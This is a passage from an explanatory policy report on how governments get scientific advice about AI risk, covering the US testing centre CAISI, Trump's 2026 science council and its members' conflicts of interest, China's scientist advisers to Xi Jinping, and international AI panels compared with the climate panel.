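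The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports may describe the same change at different stages. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee, because Congress can demand the document behind a reorganisation, but a request to keep an office informed leaves no such document. The centre was also in a poor position to resist because it had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

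CAISI's independence was never strong, although the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The president could dismiss the commerce secretary, Lutnick, at will, and Lutnick could have overruled the testers at any time. The testers' main protections were that they worked at some distance from Trump's political staff and published their findings. That distance was disappearing, and officials had already told the centre to stop publishing.

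The same story compares AI testing with car safety. The government's road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards, and it is also part of a department whose head the president appoints. If the agency changed a score to please a manufacturer, engineers elsewhere could compare the score with their own tests. A tester can therefore work under a political appointee and still be believed, as long as the results are published.

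The centre would benefit from the influence and money that supporters of the change hoped it would gain, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more support. But Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who had stopped the centre from publishing, and his office withheld the testing framework. Under the new arrangement he could hear the testers' conclusions before almost anyone else and influence whether the public heard them. Nothing public shows that he or Kratsios has changed a finding, but if either did, outsiders would have no published version to compare it with.

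### After Wiles

On 6 November Trump announced that Susie Wiles would move from chief of staff to another role, according to *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role* (Phillips, 2026). Stephen Miller replaced her three days later.

Wiles's departure mattered for AI because a chief of staff can settle disputes between advisers, and there had been many. In May alone, Commerce and the intelligence agencies were competing to run the tests, Hassett was proposing a licence that the president did not want, and Bessent and Sacks were pushing for opposite policies. Wiles had not always succeeded, however, and Sacks's call had undone weeks of work. Clayton took over part of the job in October, but he also leads an intelligence service.

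As chief of staff, Miller became one of the two people Clayton's Force answers to. He was known for his work on immigration policy and had Trump's trust, but had played little visible part in the year's arguments over testing. If Clayton's 120-day deadline for a report runs from his appointment, the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Trump has asked his science council, which Sacks co-chairs, for a separate report on AI's risks.

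## The US president's science council, 2001–2026

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) descends from the science committee that Eisenhower brought into the White House and Nixon abolished. Every president since George W. Bush has created his own version by executive order, so each could decide its size and choose nearly all its members. In March 2026 Trump chose mostly technology executives for his council. That October his administration asked the council to assess the risks of AI, including products that several members' companies make.

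### Rules on membership, meetings and conflicts

Trump's order of 23 January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), allows the council up to 24 members, including two co-chairs. The order gives those positions to the president's assistant for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, and the special adviser for AI and crypto. David Sacks left the adviser job in March 2026 but remained co-chair. The outside members receive only travel expenses. The order gave the council two years, but Trump continued it by another order in September 2025, according to a note in the Federal Register.

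Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, reprinted from Nature, reports that subcommittees do most of the council's work. Staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a government-funded research centre in Washington, largely prepare the reports, and the council's members do little of the writing.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, the law at issue in the lawsuit over Eric Schmidt's commission, also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and for the work it has to do. The committee must announce its meetings and open them to the public, except when it discusses classified or similarly protected matters. It must also keep detailed minutes and make its reports and working papers available to the public. Within a year of a public report to the president, the White House must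 tell Congress how it will act on the recommendations or why it won't.

Subcommittees can usually meet in private as long as they report to the full council, so the public may see only the last stage of the work. The rule on balance is also hard to enforce. In 1983 an anti-hunger group complained that Ronald Reagan's commission on government waste consisted of corporate executives and included nobody who depended on food aid. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the complaint because the commission's job was to apply business experience to cutting costs. PCAST would be harder to defend on that ground because Trump's order covers science and education as well as innovation and asks for members with "diverse perspectives".

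Members normally serve as special government employees, so the criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to them. The appointing official can give a member the easier waiver for advisory committees only after certifying in writing that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Even a member with a very large stake can get the waiver if the need is great enough. This suits a subject like AI chips, where the people who know most tend to own a lot of shares, but it also means the most conflicted experts can have the best case for a waiver.

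A council member needs no waiver if the conflict comes only from their job and the matter affects their whole industry in the same way. This exemption does not cover shares in their employer. Jensen Huang's Nvidia salary would therefore not prevent him from advising on general chip policy, but he would need a waiver for his Nvidia shares. Advice on very broad questions, such as whether AI is dangerous, may be too general for the conflict-of-interest ban to cover.

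### From professors to chief executives

Sources count the members differently. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted everyone who served in Trump's first term, while Nature left out the chair. The second Biden row below is a count of the posts that members listed in PCAST's AI report, *Supercharging Research* (2024).

| Council | Academics | Industry | Chief executives | Basis |
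|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Obama | At least 10 on each council | Not given | Not given | Nature; academic researchers only |
| Trump, first term | 8 of 15 | 7 | 2 | Taylor; everyone who served |
| Trump, first term | 7 of 13 | 6 | Not given | Nature; without the chair |
| Biden | 19 of 28 | 9, with government | Not given | Nature; without the chairs |
| Biden, April 2024 | 18 of 27 | 6 | 2 | Listed posts, including former and retired ones; without the White House co-chair |
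| Trump, March 2026 | 1 of 13 | 12 | 7 | Taylor's list of posts; without the co-chairs |

By any of these counts, academics held more than half the seats on Trump's first council and about two-thirds on Biden's. In March 2026 they held only one, which went to John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had shared the Nobel Prize the year before for work on quantum effects in electrical circuits.

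The kind of business member changed too. Taylor notes that earlier councils usually drew on companies' chief technology officers and heads of research. Biden's council had Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, and Google Cloud's head of security, Phil Venables. Trump's has Nvidia's chief executive and one of Google's founders. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, has served on both.

Eight of the 13 members have companies that build, supply or invest in frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Sergey Brin's Google make models. Huang's Nvidia and Su's AMD design chips for them, and Michael Dell's company sells servers. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz help lead Oracle, which is building data centres with OpenAI. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen's venture firm has at least 125 current AI investments, including a stake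 in OpenAI, and that Dell's AI servers brought in $30 billion in a year. Jacob DeWitte, a ninth member, runs a nuclear company backed by Sam Altman and hopes to power data centres. The other members besides Martinis are Bob Mumgaard, who runs a fusion company, and two entrepreneurs, David Friedberg and Fred Ehrsam.

When Trump created the council, the White House promised scientists and technologists "from industry, academia, and government" (*President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, 2025). In its March announcement, it said that more members would follow soon, but it does not appear to have named any by early December. Kenny Evans of Rice University told Nature that Trump could add 11, but the order counts the co-chairs among the 24, which leaves nine seats. If Trump gave all nine to academics, the council would have 10 academics among its 22 members other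 than the co-chairs, still a smaller share than in his first term.

### The 2024 report on AI in research

In an executive order of October 2023, Biden asked PCAST about the potential role of AI in research on "major societal and global challenges". The council already had a working group on generative AI, led by the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene. In May 2023 that group had asked the public for ideas on problems such as how people could tell real images and text from fakes. Biden's request was narrower, and Tao explained, according to the minutes of PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), that other bodies were responsible for studying AI's effects on national security, education and jobs.

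PCAST sent Biden the report on 29 April 2024. He had asked the council to write about AI but not to assess how dangerous it was. The report's five recommendations covered sharing computing power and models among researchers, opening government data, funding joint projects, using AI responsibly and fitting it into scientific work. The covering letter had a paragraph on dangers, including bias, faulty science and malicious use, but did not mention losing control of an AI system.

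Five of the ten people in the working group came from companies (3M, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Google Cloud), although industry held only 6 of the 27 outside seats on the full council. The group strongly urged Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing, models and data. Four of the five companies could expect to sell chips or cloud services for it. At the public meeting, Dally warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI research by underinvesting and called immediate funding "critical".

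The academics also had reason to want the pool, because many universities could not afford to work with advanced models. The recommendation is therefore not evidence that the companies steered the report. But Biden's council had a smaller version of the conflict of interest that critics later found in Trump's.

According to the minutes, Tao told the meeting that AI had predicted millions of stable new materials. Greene, one of the group's two leaders, later said that nobody in her field, which studies materials with unusual electronic behaviour, believed that Google DeepMind's discoveries would help to identify new ones. The letter to Biden said that scientists were using AI to design and create novel materials, but it did not mention her reservation. Anyone can still find it, because the council held the discussion in public and kept minutes.

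### What the 2026 council has produced

PCAST's list of its work under Biden has 14 reports, four letters and a joint statement with its British counterpart. They appeared between August 2022 and January 2025, about one every seven weeks, on subjects from wildfires to nutrition.

Trump took 14 months to name any outside members. In February 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter that they could find no recent public record of who was on the council or what it had done (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). He made the appointments five weeks later. FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), an article from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, noted that the executive director who led the council's staff, the roboticist Lynne Parker, had left in August 2025 and that the White House had announced no successor.

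Rock-Torcivia (2026) wrote in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* that the first recommendations were due within 90 days, which would have been late June. Trump's order contains no such deadline, and the council does not appear to have published a report by early December. This is weak evidence that the council was idle, because Biden's council published nothing until August 2022, about 11 months after he named it in September 2021. By early December, Trump's members had been in place for a little over eight months.

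Their main known assignment on AI came on 15 October 2026. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton, had agreed at its first official meeting to commission a report from PCAST. It is to evaluate AI risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those that can serve peaceful or harmful ends
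- "model control and accountability", which presumably includes whether people can keep a model to its instructions and who answers for it when they can't

The administration does not appear to have named the report's authors or set a separate deadline for it, and no draft was public by early December. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the Force's 120 days from the October meeting, so they end on 12 February 2027. A report that arrives later could not inform the Force's conclusions. Biden's council took six months to write about AI in research, an easier subject, and its working group was already in place when the order came.

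The council also has too few people who know the subject. Biosecurity is now a third of the assignment, but after the appointments the evolutionary biologist Vaughan Cooper complained that the council had "not a single biologist". Friedberg, who runs a company that genetically alters crops, comes closest. None of the 13 members is known for research on how to control models, though Brin and Zuckerberg can call on employees who study it. The order lets the co-chairs set up technical advisory groups, which could fill these gaps. They would have fewer people to borrow from other committees, however, because the administration has dismissed hundreds of the government's volunteer scientific advisers (Riddle, 2026, *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*).

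In September, Sacks, one of those co-chairs, said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

The council's access to evidence could also give its executives confidential information about their competitors. The order requires agencies to give the council information on request, as far as the law allows, and lets the co-chairs seek security clearances for members. The best American evidence on how well AI models can hack may soon be the National Security Agency's classified test results. If Brin or Zuckerberg read them, he could learn what a competitor's unreleased model can do. Officials could remove the companies' names or show the results only to staff, but then the report would benefit less from the executives' expertise.

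### Should builders judge the risks?

Some critics of the 2026 council underrate its members. FABBS wrote that the members had "minimal experience in science, research, or policy", and the Revolving Door Project wrote that they lacked technical expertise. But Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the National Academy of Engineering. Brin also returned to Google in 2023 to work on AI.

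The argument for appointing executives is that much of the knowledge about frontier AI exists only inside companies. Anthropic knew what Mythos could do before any government did. An executive can also say what a company could realistically test in 30 days or how many chips it could track, while a professor would have to guess. Presidents have also always chosen advisers who suit their priorities, and Evans told Nature that this group was "about what you would expect" from the administration.

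This is a good argument for having builders on the council, but a weaker one for choosing these builders. Dally probably knows as much as Huang about what chips make possible, and as chief scientist he did not have to answer to shareholders for Nvidia's sales. The selection also leaves out the most worried part of the industry. Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported slower development in September 2026, and none of them is a member.

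Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom Rock-Torcivia quotes, objected that nearly every member has "a direct financial stake" in the policies the council is supposed to advise on. If the risk report recommended that developers hold new models back for months of testing, Meta and Google would be delayed, and slower development could reduce demand for chips, servers and data centres. Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied against even a voluntary review in May. Since most members would gain from a faster build-out of AI, their agreement that the risks are small would be weak evidence.

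A warning from this council would carry more weight, but a reassuring report would need enough test results for outsiders to check it.

Removing the executives from PCAST would not end their access to the president. Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had offered to help him reach Trump or the administration whenever he needed to, and that "they're always available" when he calls. The law on advisory committees covers what Huang says at a council meeting but not those calls.

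## Scientists and officials who advise China's leaders, 2017–2026

American law requires the president's science council to keep minutes and make its reports public. China's leaders also consult scientists through formal channels, but the Communist Party decides what to disclose about these consultations. It usually releases only a lecturer's name and a summary of what Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, said afterwards. So it is easier to find out which scientists Xi respects than what they have told him about AI.

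### Lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, holds regular study sessions of about two hours, and an outside expert usually lectures for most of that time. Gao Wen of Peking University gave the lecture on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the next AI lecture on 25 April 2025.

Officials choose the lecturer and revise the text with him until it fits the leader's priorities, according to ChinaTalk. One professor who lectured in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. Few scientists anywhere get so much time with so many leaders, but this vetting would make it very hard for a lecturer to present an unwelcome test result.

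Lower officials also learn from the sessions what the leadership wants, as the scholar Yiyi Lu explained in a passage quoted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). After the 2025 session, leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions. Xi had talked about both growth and risk, but the Zhejiang Party secretary pledged to "seize opportunities, gather strength, raise standards", as quoted by Lingua Sinica.

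ChinaTalk takes it as a good sign that both lecturers had spoken about AI's dangers. This is fair for Zheng, who had called AI a double-edged sword. But Gao's best-known work on the subject, a paper he co-wrote on the security risks of human-level AI, came out in 2021, three years after his lecture, so it doesn't show that he warned the Politburo. Neither lecture is public.

### Committees, memos and institutes

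The government's national AI plan of July 2017 came with a committee of outside advisers that included Gao. The science ministry later set up a second committee, on AI governance, under Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2023 the Party took more direct control of science policy through a new Central Science and Technology Commission. Goodrich (2024) calls this commission secretive in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*. The reorganisation plan, translated in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), kept a separate advisory commission of experts and had it report to the new body.

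Scientists can also write to the leadership. Typically, a professor or a member of one of the two national academies for science and engineering drafts a memo of a few pages. The university, the academy or the state news agency Xinhua, which also produces restricted bulletins, sends it to the central offices of the Party or the government. Staff there pick out a few memos for the leaders and often shorten them. A leader who approves of one may write an instruction in the margin, and ministries then have to respond.

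The most famous example dates from March 1986, when four scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping that China was falling behind in advanced technology. Deng's son-in-law helped get the letter to him, and Deng endorsed it two days after it was dated. The letter led to the 863 Program, a large state research fund in which Zheng Nanning later served as a chief scientist.

People know about that letter because the government is proud of it. Most memos, and the leaders' comments on them, are marked restricted or secret, so an author can often say only that a leader responded. The memos that became public are mostly ones that succeeded, which makes the channel look more effective than it probably is. Universities reward professors whose memos win a leader's comment, which gives professors a reason to recommend what the leader already favours. None of the memos in the public record appears to be about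 extreme risks from AI.

State-linked institutes supply most of the technical evidence. Several, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, test models for output that would embarrass the government or for dangerous abilities, such as giving advice on making toxic chemicals. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the quality of this testing was sometimes unclear.

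### Yao, Xue and Zhang

Three Tsinghua professors have done much to bring warnings about extreme risk into Chinese policy debates.

| | Andrew Yao | Xue Lan | Zhang Ya-Qin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and post | Computer scientist; heads Tsinghua's College of AI | Policy scholar; heads its institute for international AI governance | Engineer; heads its institute for AI industry research |
| Other ties | Graduates of his "Yao Class" have founded leading AI start-ups | Chairs the national expert committee on AI governance | President of the search company Baidu until 2019 |
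| On extreme risk | Helps convene talks between Chinese and Western scientists on existential risk | Co-wrote a 2024 article in Science warning of an irreversible loss of control | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction |
| Evidence of access | A public letter from Xi, June 2024 | Three Politburo lectures; adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Little that is public |

Yao, the only Turing Award winner working in China, is the bluntest of the three. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

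A few weeks earlier, Xi had written to Yao in answer to a letter from him. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) treats Xi's letter as one sign that he was listening to such warnings, but the published text is about teaching and research and doesn't show that the two discussed extinction. It does show that Xi respects Yao and that Yao can get a letter to him, which few scientists can do.

Xue has the strongest record of access, though none of his three lectures was at a session on AI. The latest, in 2019, was about managing emergencies. He gives much the same warning abroad and at home. On 30 April 2026 he spoke about existential risk at an event on Capitol Hill (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges*, 2026). In July he told People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that loss of control was the "most concerning" kind of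 AI risk (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). The Party would probably not have printed this if its leaders thought the subject foolish.

### How the official wording changed

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* could mean that models will stay under human control, that hackers won't steal them, or that they won't criticise the Party. Readers outside the government often can't ask the official which meaning was intended.

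| Date | Text | Wording | Link to an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi at the first study session | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | Inferred; Gao's lecture is secret |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms for AI | AI "always under human control" | Documented; Xue chaired the committee |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum | A system for supervising AI safety | Inferred |
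| February 2025 | Document from the new safety association | "Early warning thresholds" for catastrophic or existential risks | Documented; scientists helped found it |
| April 2025 | Xi at the second study session | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Inferred |
| September 2026 | China's account of Xi's talks with Trump | AI "always under human control" | Inferred; same phrase as in 2021 |

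The Third Plenum was a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that set economic and social policy for the next five years. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that the meeting's decision put AI in a section on threats to public safety such as natural disasters. That suggests the drafters had large-scale harm in mind, although the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The drafters had been at work since the previous November, and Yao spoke only 11 days before the meeting opened, so the speech can't have caused the passage, though earlier private advice could have.

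ChinaTalk sees an echo of the safety association's document in Xi's April 2025 call for early warning, and concludes that Yao's and Xue's thinking "clearly" resonated with China's top leaders. "Clearly" is too strong, because China's 2007 Emergency Response Law already had chapters on monitoring and early warning and on emergency response, so an official could have applied the standard language for floods and epidemics to AI. Xue might still deserve some credit, since emergency management is one of his specialities.

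Another phrase apparently changed meaning as it passed from an adviser to Xi. Xue had led a report that called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country gains when one of them prevents a disaster. Xi said that AI could become an "international public good", but he was talking about sharing the technology's benefits with poorer countries. If his drafters borrowed the phrase from Xue, they dropped its reference to preventing disasters.

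The phrase "always under human control" can be traced the furthest. In the 2021 norms, it summed up the rights to refuse an AI service, to stop using it at any time, and to shut the system down. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that China used similar words in a diplomatic initiative in 2023, and that Xi's officials used them again after he met Trump in September 2026. By then the phrase expressed a diplomatic aim and gave nobody the right to shut down a system.

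### The safety association

The advisers' influence is best documented in the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Yao and Zhang publicly called for a Chinese AI safety institute in July 2024, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. The association launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a network of existing institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now runs a security centre at Tsinghua, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues traced this history using dozens of interviews, and credit a small group of well-connected experts with bringing the idea to China from Britain's 2023 summit.

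When Singer and colleagues wrote about the association in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute has more than 100 staff and a budget of about £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English at the time. Geopolitechs called it a loose network without a secretariat. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order.

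### Have the warnings moved the leadership?

There is a case that these advisers have influenced China's leaders. Xi praised Yao, who talks about the risk of extinction from AI, and Politburo officials chose lecturers who take AI's risks seriously. Xi's own language about these risks became more specific between 2018 and 2025, and he used it at a session meant to instruct Chinese officials, where he had no need to impress foreigners. The Economist reported that in 2024 the industry ministry wanted researchers to test models for threats to humans.

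The other reading is that leaders talk about safety because it helps them control information at home and gain standing abroad. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require safety assessments, but mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, expects the Party to tie the alignment of advanced models (the goals and limits that developers train into them) to its own system of rule. The association fits the idea that leaders want standing abroad. Other countries had left China out of their network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) described the association as a way for China to join international discussions.

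What Chinese companies have to do is better evidence than what Xi says. If the warnings had changed policy much, the government would presumably make developers test for dangerous abilities before release. Instead, a planned national AI law dropped off the government's agenda in 2024, when most security officials thought that falling behind the United States was the greater danger. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law tells the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring but sets no test that a model must pass. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

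The scientists have probably changed what officials can say about AI more than what companies must do. This has some value because an official who wants stricter testing can now quote Xi. But a government that wanted a reputation for caution without requiring much more of companies would allow roughly the same thing.

Executives compete with the scientists for the attention of China's leaders. Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. In April, Xi mainly stressed that China should rely on its own technology and concentrate on applying it.

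### The 2026 talks with the United States

Fu Ying's centre had helped prepare for official talks. Since October 2019 it had held 14 rounds of unofficial discussions on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, according to Tsinghua CISS. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue. China announced this as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Nobody has shown that the unofficial discussions led to the agreement.

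The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who manages economic policy, led the Chinese delegation opposite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Diplomats had led China's side at the previous official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. China Daily's short report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and names no scientist. Yao or Xue may have helped to write He Lifeng's brief, but a negotiator who is also responsible for tariffs can trade a safety measure for access to chips.

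Later that week the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). By early December, neither appears to have announced that the round had taken place. Xi and Trump did meet in Shenzhen in November, where Xi again called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global rules (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

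Xi's consistent support for such talks could reflect either a fear of losing control of AI or a wish to look responsible next to Trump.

### Conflicts of interest and public dissent

American law required David Sacks to disclose his investments, so reporters could count them. Senior Chinese officials report their assets to the Party, which doesn't publish the reports, and outsiders have no comparable filing to consult for the professors who advise those officials. Zhang's years at Baidu are public knowledge, but it is much harder to find out whether he or Yao now holds shares in AI companies.

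The advisers' employers may matter more than the shares they own. The presidents of Chinese universities are generally Party officials, and the state pays for the laboratories. The heads of the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are among China's most vocal scientists on safety, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, but both institutions also build advanced models. They have the same mixed incentives as Google or Meta, but answer to the government instead of shareholders.

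Chinese experts can criticise some AI policies in public. The Jamestown Foundation found complaints about wasted money and the effects on workers, as well as a group of advisers who want to go faster. Criticising Xi is far more dangerous. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised him in 2018. The university suspended Xu the next year, and in 2020 the police detained him for several days and he lost his job. In the United States, Richard Garwin testified against the supersonic airliner Nixon supported and kept his career, although Nixon later abolished his science advisory committee.

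This makes the advisers' praise hard to interpret. In the People's Daily interview, Xue admired the "vision and foresight" of Xi's approach and said no other country was as proactive in guiding AI. He may believe this, and may also know that the newspaper would not have printed the warning about losing control without it. When the interviewer asked whether a pause in developing frontier models could work, Xue didn't answer directly. He described AI that improves itself without human engineers and called that a stage "that must be avoided".

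## International scientific panels on AI, 2023–2026

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin advise Chinese officials in private, but they were also senior advisers to the public International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the report. He also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and sits on the European Union's, so a leader who hears the same warning from all three is not getting three independent opinions.

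The AI panels can be compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has reviewed research for governments since 1988. Governments edit the climate panel's summaries line by line but do not edit the AI panels' text.

| | Climate panel | AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governments nominate scientists; an elected bureau chooses | Britain chose Bengio, who leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The European Commission, after an open call |
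| Interests | Declared on a confidential form | Contributors' institutions printed | Members must disclose conflicts | Declarations published; no AI company staff |
| Who approves the text | Governments, for the summary | Bengio and the writers | The 40 members | The members, by majority for an alert |
| Policy recommendations | No | No | No | Advice on enforcing one law |
| Who must respond | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The EU's AI Office, to an alert |

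### How governments edit the climate panel's summaries

The climate panel's authors write chapters totaling thousands of pages, then meet government delegates for about a week to agree on a summary of a few dozen pages. Delegates discuss each sentence until no government objects to it. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing.

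At one such meeting in Brussels in April 2007, the scientists wanted to state with "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were already affecting many natural systems. China and Saudi Arabia objected to the level of confidence. The delegates kept the statement but dropped the confidence level, so a minister who read it could not tell how sure the scientists were.

Governments cut more at a meeting in Berlin in 2014, including charts that divided emissions by countries' income. Fast-growing countries feared that negotiators would use the charts to assign obligations. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had coordinated the chapter on international agreements, complained in a public letter that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He said they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable.

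The process is usually less destructive than in these examples. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of the summaries from that round of reports and found in 2016 that government review generally made them longer, often by adding explanations and examples. The deleted charts and paragraphs also remained in the full chapters. But few leaders read the chapters, and the worst cuts in Berlin concerned which countries should do what, the part a head of government most needs.

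The argument for tolerating this is that governments will find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. But the commitment is weak. In October 2018 governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the meeting "welcome" the report and agreed only to "note" it. The United States had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Still, the four governments were disputing the wording of the meeting's response and did not try to reopen the science.

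### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared review of the science on general-purpose AI, and Britain commissioned it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul.

| Edition | Contributors | Who nominated advisers | Summit it was meant to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 96 experts | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Paris |
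| February 2026 | More than 100 experts | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | New Delhi |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), the government nominees gave "technical feedback only", while Bengio and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The nominees tend to be specialists. Australia's, for example, was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies.

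The United States nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine. China took part in both. The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), uses the word "backed", which overstates the governments' role. They supplied advisers but did not approve the text, so a prime minister can ignore the report without contradicting anything the government has signed.

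The report also depends on Britain for its staff. Its secretariat is part of the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD, which follows international negotiations. The institute tests many of the models under discussion, so the writers can easily consult experts. They also have a reason to soften criticism of the institute's methods, although nothing public suggests that they have done so.

The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement among experts by describing it. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought people were likely to lose control of advanced AI, some thought this implausible, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the result would be so severe. This is an honest account of a divided field, but it does not show how many experts held each opinion or what "modest" meant. The report has no fixed scale for likelihood like the one used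 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A prime minister therefore cannot average the experts' opinions, as Barack Obama could have averaged his advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound.

The writers had a reason to avoid numbers, since there are no past cases of such a disaster from which to calculate a rate. But they could have asked their contributors for anonymous probability estimates and published them all. Readers would then have known whether five experts or fifty thought it likely.

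### The UN panel and American opposition

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied or accepted nomination for its 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and António Guterres, then secretary-general, proposed a list. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. IISD counted two nominees from the United States and others from countries including Iran, Israel and Russia.

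The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports, and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the UN's record of the meeting. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the US government is still the one best placed to act on the panel's findings.

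The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects it covers, from security and the economy to child safety. The members warned that by the time evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio's 2025 report had called this the "evidence dilemma", so he probably brought the idea to the UN. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, cared more about who controls the technology, and said that the forces driving AI "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

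Eryk Salvaggio, in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), objected to the panel's definition of AI, which resembles earlier ones from the OECD and the EU but with less mention of the people who design and train the systems. A government that copies it into law could end up regulating "AI systems" with no clear idea of who is responsible. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm, so the fault is inconsistency. Forty people who have to agree on a definition will tend to drop whatever any of them disputes, much as government delegates do.

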